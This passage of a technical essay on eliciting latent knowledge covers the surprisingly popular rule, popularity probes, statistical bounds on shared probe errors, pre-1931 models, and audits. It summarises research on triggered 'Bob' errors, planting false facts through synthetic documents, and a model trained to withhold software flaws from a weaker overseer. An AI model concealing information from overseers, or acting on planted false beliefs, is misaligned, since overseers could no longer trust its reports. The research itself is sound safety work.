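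### Why votes and confidence are not enough

Prelec and colleagues proved that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with unlimited numbers of perfectly rational people. Their proof compares two questions. One asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't, and the other asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They chose the numbers so that the votes and confidence are identical for both questions.

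| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | yes |
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The questions differ in how many people would have said yes if the correct answer had been the opposite one. If Philadelphia were the capital, about 95% of people would say yes, so 67% is low. If Columbia were not the capital, only 17% would, so 67% is high. Votes and confidence don't contain this information, but forecasts do, because people who are unsure of the answer forecast a yes vote between the two cases.

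*The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes the difficulty as an identification problem, in which the same data fit more than one state of the world. The scores of several features that track human beliefs resemble votes with confidence attached, so more precise scores would not solve the problem.

For questions with two possible answers, the rule's guarantee rests on these assumptions:

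- Each person has some private evidence, independent of other people's once we fix which answer is true.
- Everyone starts from the same background odds, knows how common each kind of evidence would be under either answer, and reasons correctly from this.
- People report honestly and vote by a common threshold.
- The crowd is unlimited, and not everyone votes for the correct answer.

Let v be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and w the share who would vote for it if it were false. Under the assumptions, v is larger than w, because evidence for an answer is more common when the answer is true. A person who gives the correct answer a probability q forecasts

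qv + (1 − q)w

votes for it. This is less than v unless q is 1. The average forecast is therefore too low, and the correct answer beats it.

Real people fall short of these assumptions, but the rule still helped. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which Prelec and colleagues measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The gain was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

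In the art price judgments, people decided whether a modern artwork was worth more than $30,000, and they all knew that few are. The average art professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority vote of professionals had only a 10% chance. The vote counted the same background belief once per person. The rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

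### When the rule fails

If everyone gives the same wrong answer, the rule chooses it. Suppose everyone says yes and the average forecast is that 97% will. Yes is more popular than forecast, so the rule chooses yes. No forecast can exceed 100%, so the rule can never overturn a unanimous answer. This is a severe limit for a disagreement check, because silent errors are by definition unanimous, and applying the rule to the candidates' labels would leave all of them in place.

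The rule also fails if the people who know the truth cannot foresee the majority's error. In the Philadelphia example, suppose the 20% who know about Harrisburg think it is common knowledge and expect only 10% of people to say "yes". The average forecast falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. "Yes" gets 80% of the votes, so it is now surprisingly popular. People tend to expect others to resemble them. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes a study in which students were asked to wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus. Those who agreed expected 61% of others to agree, while those who refused expected 30%.

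A minority can also know that it is a minority and still be wrong. Suppose 97% of people say that the Earth is round and expect 98% to say so, while the 3% who say it is flat expect 90% to say round. The average forecast for "round" is 97.8%, slightly more than its actual share, so the rule chooses "flat". Such a minority violates the assumption that everyone reasons correctly from shared background knowledge, but a team would not see this in the votes and forecasts.

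Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can only be as good as the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be false. Before October 2026, there was no informed minority of multiplication specialists like the people who knew about Harrisburg, unless someone had privately found the algorithm.

### Tests with language models

Tests of the rule on language models in 2025 and 2026 have mostly been disappointing, although models seem to suit it because they can easily produce thousands of answers and forecasts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five models yes/no questions and asked them to predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. They sampled each model 25 times per question and tried the rule within each model and across all five.

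No method of combining answers, including this one, reliably beat a single answer. On 100 factual questions, the rule changed each model's accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points compared with a majority vote. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, no method did better than chance. On 35 expert questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, but reversing the models' own majority answers would have worked about as well, because those were right only 9% to 29% of the time. An appendix describes the rule as giving large gains on this test, but the accuracies reported for individual models, 8% to 29%, contradict that.

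In the same experiments, the models' stated confidence followed the level of agreement almost as closely as it followed correctness, and the models were much better at predicting the crowd's answers than at answering correctly. Even when the researchers showed them random strings of characters and made them pick A, B, C or D, the correlation between some pairs of models reached 0.35. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models that exchange opinions reach confident agreement on false claims.

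Instead of asking for forecasts, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimated them from how often one model gives an answer when another does, across many questions. With these forecasts, the rule did worse than a majority vote in theory and in simulations. With four simulated models that were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accurate on two-option questions, a vote was right 85.1% of the time and the rule 79.9%. A reversed version, which uses the forecasts each model would have implied had it given the other answer, was right 90.5% of the time.

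The rule and its reversed version give different answers in one of the paper's examples, where two models are always right and two guess. When both guessers choose the wrong answer, the vote is tied at two each. The two accurate models always agree, so each one's answer predicts the other's, and the forecast for the right answer is 2.33 votes out of 4. It gets only 2, so the rule chooses the wrong answer. The reversed version lowers the forecast to 1.67, so it chooses the right answer.

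The reversed version treats close agreement between models as a sign of quality, which can be a mistake for candidate truth features. If the two models that always agree were copies with the same misconception, the votes could look the same and the reversed rule would side with the misconception. On real data with four strong models, the reversed rule gained about half a point to one point over majority voting. On 13,886 questions where at least two of those models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17.2% of the time and the reversed rule 18.7%. Weighting each model by an accuracy estimated without labels was right 24.8% of the time, but most of the shared errors remained.

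The rule may help confidence scores more than answers. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested it and several related rules on 871 code-review questions judged by four models. All the rules were about one point less accurate than a majority vote, but they reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21 to 32 percent. Better calibration would help people decide which answers to check, although an average improvement does not show that confidence fell on the mistakes all four models shared. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) also tried a variant of the rule, with three models that marked students' work, and treats the results as exploratory.

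These tests relied on what the models wrote, the probabilities of their next words, or patterns in their answers, not on probes. No published test seems to compare a probe for popular opinion with candidate truth features.

### A probe for what most people think

The closest precedent comes from ordinary classifiers, which cannot themselves predict how others will answer. Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, trained 15 classifiers on data such as medical measurements. For each one, they also trained a second program to predict, from the same input, what share of the other classifiers would agree with it. They compared the average forecast with the actual votes. This method's accuracy was 96.1% on a breast cancer dataset, against 95.1% for a weighted majority vote, and 77.2% against 74.8% on a credit dataset. Most of the gains they reported were on inputs that split the classifiers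 almost evenly, such as eight votes to seven, whereas silent errors involve no split.

Inside a language model, a popularity probe could supply the forecast. Researchers would survey people on many statements and train the probe to predict the share who accept each one. The candidates' outputs would replace the votes. The comparison would have to use the candidates' probabilities rather than their labels, because unanimous labels always pass the rule.

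Suppose three candidates give "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" probabilities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. All three label it true, so the disagreement flag isn't triggered. The popularity probe gives it 0.92. Popularity and probability can't be compared directly, so the team first has to measure what the candidates usually give to statements that popular. If their average score for such statements is usually 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then this statement's average of 0.75 is 3.6 standard deviations too low. That would be a reason to check the statement despite the agreement.

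Such a gap appears only if the candidates partly reflect what the model knows beyond popular opinion. That is possible, since the truth probe in the persona experiment picked up a mixture of truth and period opinion during role-play. If a feature tracked only human belief, its score would follow popularity and any gap would be noise. Gaps could also have ordinary causes, such as an unfamiliar name in a statement, and people would spend time investigating those.

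The survey would have to record expert opinion, not lay opinion, as in a search for a candidate that departs from human belief. On the multiplication question, a probe fitted to experts' answers would have given about 0.05, and so would all the candidates, unless the model had found the algorithm and some candidate reflected it.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also suggest using forecasts to mark questions that need outside evidence, rather than to choose answers. A popularity probe could sort the candidates' unanimous answers this way. If the candidates all reject a statement that most experts accept, expert belief cannot explain their agreement. If they all accept it, expert belief explains the agreement completely, and the agreement adds little to what a survey of experts would show. This second group would contain the shared misconceptions, but also nearly everything that experts know.

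## How can a shared blind spot be measured?

A popularity probe can pick out the unanimous answers that repeat what most experts think, but it can't show which of them are wrong. To find that out, a team needs to test the candidates on questions with verified answers before anyone relies on the absence of a disagreement flag.

The rate of silent errors that come from expert misconceptions is the product of two numbers:

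silent errors that follow experts = e × r

The share of questions on which the candidates all repeat an expert mistake is e × r, where e is the share of questions on which experts are wrong and r is the share of those on which every candidate repeats the mistake. If experts in some field are wrong about 2% of questions and the candidates all repeat the mistake on 80% of those, the error goes unnoticed on 1.6% of questions. Nobody knows e for today's beliefs. A test on mistakes that people have already discovered can estimate r, at least for similar mistakes, and an audit of accepted answers can estimate e × r.

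### Counting unanimous errors

To estimate r, a team collects verified questions that most people or most experts got wrong, runs every surviving candidate on them, and counts the questions that all the candidates get wrong. The team has to keep the questions that the model answers wrongly, which von Klinski and colleagues discarded because they were studying lies.

Suppose the team tries n questions and finds no unanimous error. If the true rate is p and the questions are independent random draws, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

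(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 300 clean questions, the bound is about 1%. If some unanimous errors turn up, the bound is higher:

| Questions tried | Bound with no unanimous errors | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Ten rewordings of one myth count as a single question if the candidates get all ten right or wrong together. If 300 statements come from 30 such myths, the bound for a clean result is 9.5% instead of 1%.

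A team has to test its candidates on verified questions that it didn't use to choose them, and use those questions only once. If it chose a set of candidates because they made no unanimous errors on some questions, they will make none when tested on the same questions again. A set with a true unanimous error rate of 5% has about a 4.8% chance of making no such errors on 59 questions. If the team tries 20 such sets, the chance that at least one makes none is about 63%, assuming that their results are independent.

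The bound also applies only to questions like those sampled. Finding no shared errors in three hundred questions about popular psychology doesn't bound how often the candidates share errors about chemistry.

### Why known misconceptions are too easy

Lists of misconceptions are easy to find. Khatun and Brown (2024) collected 102 in *TruthEval*, including the claim that the Great Wall of China is the only human-made object visible from the Moon. All 102 are false, so a candidate that classified every statement as false would get a perfect score. To prevent this, a team would have to add true statements that most people reject. Rewording the items is risky because it can change whether they are true. Namjoo and colleagues, who needed false answers that contain negative words, warn in their instructions that adding "not" can make an answer true. For example, negating the myth that ostriches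 bury their heads produces a true statement.

A bigger problem is that a misconception gets onto such a list only after someone has corrected it, so modern text contains the correction, as it does for the aether. Khatun and Brown took many of their statements from Wikipedia, and they note that most of the sources they used are already in language models' training data. Current models therefore endorse such myths less often than people do. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) reports a mean belief score of 85 for the claim that people learn best in their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory, and scores of 71, 63 and 54 for other misconceptions in the survey. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025), two models endorsed 8% of the myths and two others endorsed 22% and 24%, compared with human figures of 51% and 63%.

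Probes in such models would probably label most of these myths false too. A team could then find no unanimous errors on 300 myths and conclude that r is below 1%, even though r could be close to 100% for a mistake that nobody has corrected.

Corrections don't always reach the training text, though. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched public training datasets for errors that official bodies had already corrected. In a legal dataset, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors in European Union laws (95.5%) remained uncorrected. A corpus of scientific papers contained about 12,200 that journals had retracted, and for an estimated 79% of these, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of how this affects a model. In it, OLMo 3 7B answered confidently without accounting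 for later revisions or retractions.

Gracia also asked five models 59 questions whose answers differ between the original and the corrected text, without showing them either version. All five gave the erroneous answer on three questions and the corrected answer on six. The shared answer was therefore wrong on a third of the nine questions where all five models matched the same version, although with so few questions the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 65%. In one of the three errors, all five models said that a safety test for plastics that touch food was optional, as the law stated when first published, but the corrected law requires it.

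Official corrections are therefore a useful source of verified questions, since the corrected text settles the answer and is often missing from the training data. When Gracia showed the models both versions without labels, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version had its date and the correction had its official label, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

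The results don't directly apply to probes, because the models gave neither version in more than half of their answers, and a true/false probe can't do that. Also, an AI model did the classifying and marking, and a law student checked only some of it. Most importantly, these errors are slips in a document, which a model can copy from the page, rather than mistakes experts made when reasoning from the evidence.

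### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can keep later corrections out of a model by training it only on text from before a certain date, then score its candidate truth features against what people have learned since. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1930 does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

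Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained the largest such model they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court rulings published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, which is smaller and has an earlier cutoff date. Nearly 98% of its text comes from books that Harvard Library digitised.

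Luo and colleagues compared the two on 1,744 historical events, asking each model to explain the event and give its year. Each result in the table is a range. The lower figure counts only answers with the correct year and details, and the higher one counts all answers with correct details, whatever year they give.

| | Talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
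| Last year of text | 1930 | 1913 |
| Size of training text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Events recalled from before the cutoff | 34.5–53.3% | 6.2–20.3% |
| Events recalled from after the cutoff | 0–0.9% | 0.1–0.6% |

The last row measures leakage, which is later information in the training text. Old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of Talkie still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM gave correct information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to a series of volumes that began before 1913 and passed the filter because it used the year the series started.

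The low leakage figures are less reassuring than they look, because these models also fail to recall most of what they were meant to learn. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as readily as events from its own period, the higher figures would imply that about 3% of later events had leaked (0.6 / 20.3). The same calculation gives 1.7% for Talkie. A leak about one scientific question would be even harder to notice, and Luo and colleagues warn that their tests would miss leaked social values.

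No published work seems to have fitted truth probes to either model. The closest is Breen's website *Who does Talkie say it is?*, which shows how Talkie answers "Who are you?" when single units inside it are turned up or down. The website is about the characters the model can play and doesn't test truth.

A probe experiment would be fairly simple to set up. A team could fit candidates to statements that people judged correctly in 1930, apply the usual consistency tests, and check how the surviving candidates label "The continents move", which most geologists rejected at the time, and a few hundred similar statements. Part of the list could come from the statements in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that past figures believed and that are false today. The share that every surviving candidate gets wrong estimates r for mistakes that the model's text does not correct.

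Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but with text from the web. The project's page, talkie-lm, offers it for controlled comparisons. If every candidate truth feature in Talkie marked the claim that continents move as false, and at least one in the twin marked it as true, the difference would show how much a test on a modern model depends on corrections in its training text.

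One problem with the experiment is that models trained on old text are weak, partly because scanning software garbles old print. On a set of grade-school science questions, Talkie answered 55.8% correctly and TypewriterLM 43.3%, compared with 77.4% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. If a probe gets a 1930 belief wrong, the model may not encode any answer on that subject, so the team should first check that its candidates are right about facts people already knew in 1930.

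The team should also fit its probes to the base version of Talkie. Levine and colleagues trained the chat version using one modern Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, which could have introduced modern ideas. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer activations over written answers. On texts from 1831 to 1930, models trained only on old text did best when scored by the probability they assigned to each answer, but commercial models did better when writing freely.

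The list of what people believed in 1930 has to come from surveys, textbooks and historians. Yakura and colleagues caution that talking to a model trained on old text does not establish what people of the time believed.

The most serious limit is that these models contain less knowledge than the experts of their time had. They can show how large a blind spot is when a model has only absorbed its sources, but not whether a stronger model would contain a model-belief feature that is right where the experts were wrong. Levine and colleagues ask whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. Talkie is far from being able to do that. When given examples of Python programs, it has written correct new ones, but only single-line programs and small changes to the examples.

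### Beliefs overturned after the training cutoff

Any model becomes an old-text model as time passes. If experts change their minds about a question after a model's training data end, those data contain no corrections, and the model can still be as capable as current models. The multiplication result would be such a case for any model trained before October 2026, once someone has verified the proof.

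There are few such questions. If a team found five and the candidates made no unanimous errors on them, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unanimous error would still be 45%. With ten, it would be 26%. The questions also aren't a random sample of expert errors, because the overturned beliefs are ones that someone had a reason to doubt and a way to test.

A team could collect more overturned beliefs by keeping its old models. A model trained on text up to 2023 can be tested on questions settled since then, while a newer model's training data may already include the answers. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, which other researchers built mainly for financial forecasting. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, and the largest have 4 billion parameters. Pooling the beliefs overturned after each cutoff would give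 a larger sample, but the models would again be weak.

### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can also create a blind spot in a model, so that they know exactly which answers are wrong. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make mistakes whenever the prompt contains the name "Bob", because nobody can check the results of an experiment that uses questions too hard for experts.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 models, made by fine-tuning eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters separately on each of twelve sets of questions. In the addition set, a character named Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 32 = 63. In the set about capitals, Bob thinks that a region's most populous city is its capital, a mistake people make about Philadelphia. That error was hard for the models to learn.

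Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to the easiest quarter of the questions in prompts that named Alice, for whom the model answers correctly, and tested them on the hardest quarter in prompts that named Bob. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to follow Bob had 0.53 and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts had 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between them. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. This suggests that it may work poorly when fitted directly to questions that people can't answer.

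A team could run its whole procedure on these models, from the search to the disagreement flag, and count how often every surviving candidate matches Bob's answer instead of Alice's. The results would depend on the layer, because some probes in later layers reproduced Bob's answers. The models imitate systematic mistakes on questions harder than those used for fitting, but they also learned the right answers for Alice, and a model with a real misconception may not have learned them.

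The name "Bob" also acts as a trigger, which a real misconception lacks. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that records the outputs of probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measures how far the outputs on a new question depart from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. People hold a misconception in every context, so the model might have no normal pattern to depart from.

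*Believe It or Not* plants false facts that need no trigger. For each fact, the researchers had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the fact was true. They mixed these with an equal number of web pages and trained a model on the mixture. Ordinary truth probes then scored the planted claims as true and tended to label the real facts false. Letting a model reason longer made almost no difference.

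The researchers also searched for a direction that would expose the planted claims. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and combined these with 20 facts they had not planted. They then tested each fact with probes fitted to the other 59. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. One of those five was the false claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.

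The claims about later events best imitate an error that developers share, because nothing in the model's original training contradicts them. They were also the ones that no probe caught, so adding more linear candidates would probably not have triggered the flag. Even the successes may overstate how well the method works. The documents the researchers generated used more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on that difference, which would be absent when a misconception appears in ordinary text.

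*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows that a planted blind spot can be narrow. The researchers measured an internal signal for falsity, which averaged 0.534 on false facts and 0.007 on true ones in the original model. After they trained a model on one false fact, the signal for that fact fell to 0.006, but it was still 0.324 for false facts they had planted in other models. Testing the model on other falsehoods would therefore not have revealed the one it had absorbed.

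Planted facts are also mostly isolated claims added in a short burst of training, while a misconception that experts have held for decades shapes what they measure and how they explain related facts. Planted facts may therefore be easier to detect. Other model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault, imitate a different problem. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold software flaws that a weaker overseer would miss. This is concealment of information the model has, not a mistake it shares with its developers.

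### Auditing answers that raise no flag

An audit avoids the problem of choosing test questions. The team draws a random sample of the unflagged answers that people are about to accept, finds out by experiment or outcome whether each is right, and counts the wrong ones. If 5% of unflagged answers are wrong, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) and find about three on average. For the same chance of finding an error, the team needs 299 checks if the rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%.

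An audit of 59 unflagged answers would very probably have exposed the shared blind spot in the earlier example of three 94%-accurate candidates.

An audit can measure a shared blind spot only if its checks don't repeat the candidates' mistake. In the SmartVault, a guard who inspects the diamond by eye will accept a good fake, so the audit needs a test that the fake cannot pass, such as measuring the stone's density. If the checkers rely on expert opinion and repeat 80% of the silent errors, a true silent error rate of 5% looks like 1%, and the team needs 299 checks instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

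Some answers can't be settled in time. Suppose the team draws 100 unflagged answers, settles 59 of them, and finds all 59 right. The upper bound on the error rate is then 5% for answers of the kind it could settle. But if the other 41 were all wrong, about 44% of unflagged answers could be silent errors. Dropping the unsettled answers from the sample would hide this possibility. Misconceptions are also more likely among the unsettled answers, because a mistake that is easy to check seldom lasts long.

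The team has to sample from the answers people use rather than from all the answers the candidates approve. In the earlier SmartVault example, fakes made up 0.5% of possible plans but 39% of the plans the system chose by picking the best-looking of a hundred. Auditing 59 random plans would find a fake only about a quarter of the time, while auditing seven of the system's chosen plans would find one about 97% of the time.

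Sampling is impractical for establishing very low error rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million unflagged answers are wrong, a team would need about 3 million checks with no errors. If one unflagged error could do irreparable damage, the team also has to audit answers before anyone acts on them, so it can't wait for outcomes to reveal mistakes.
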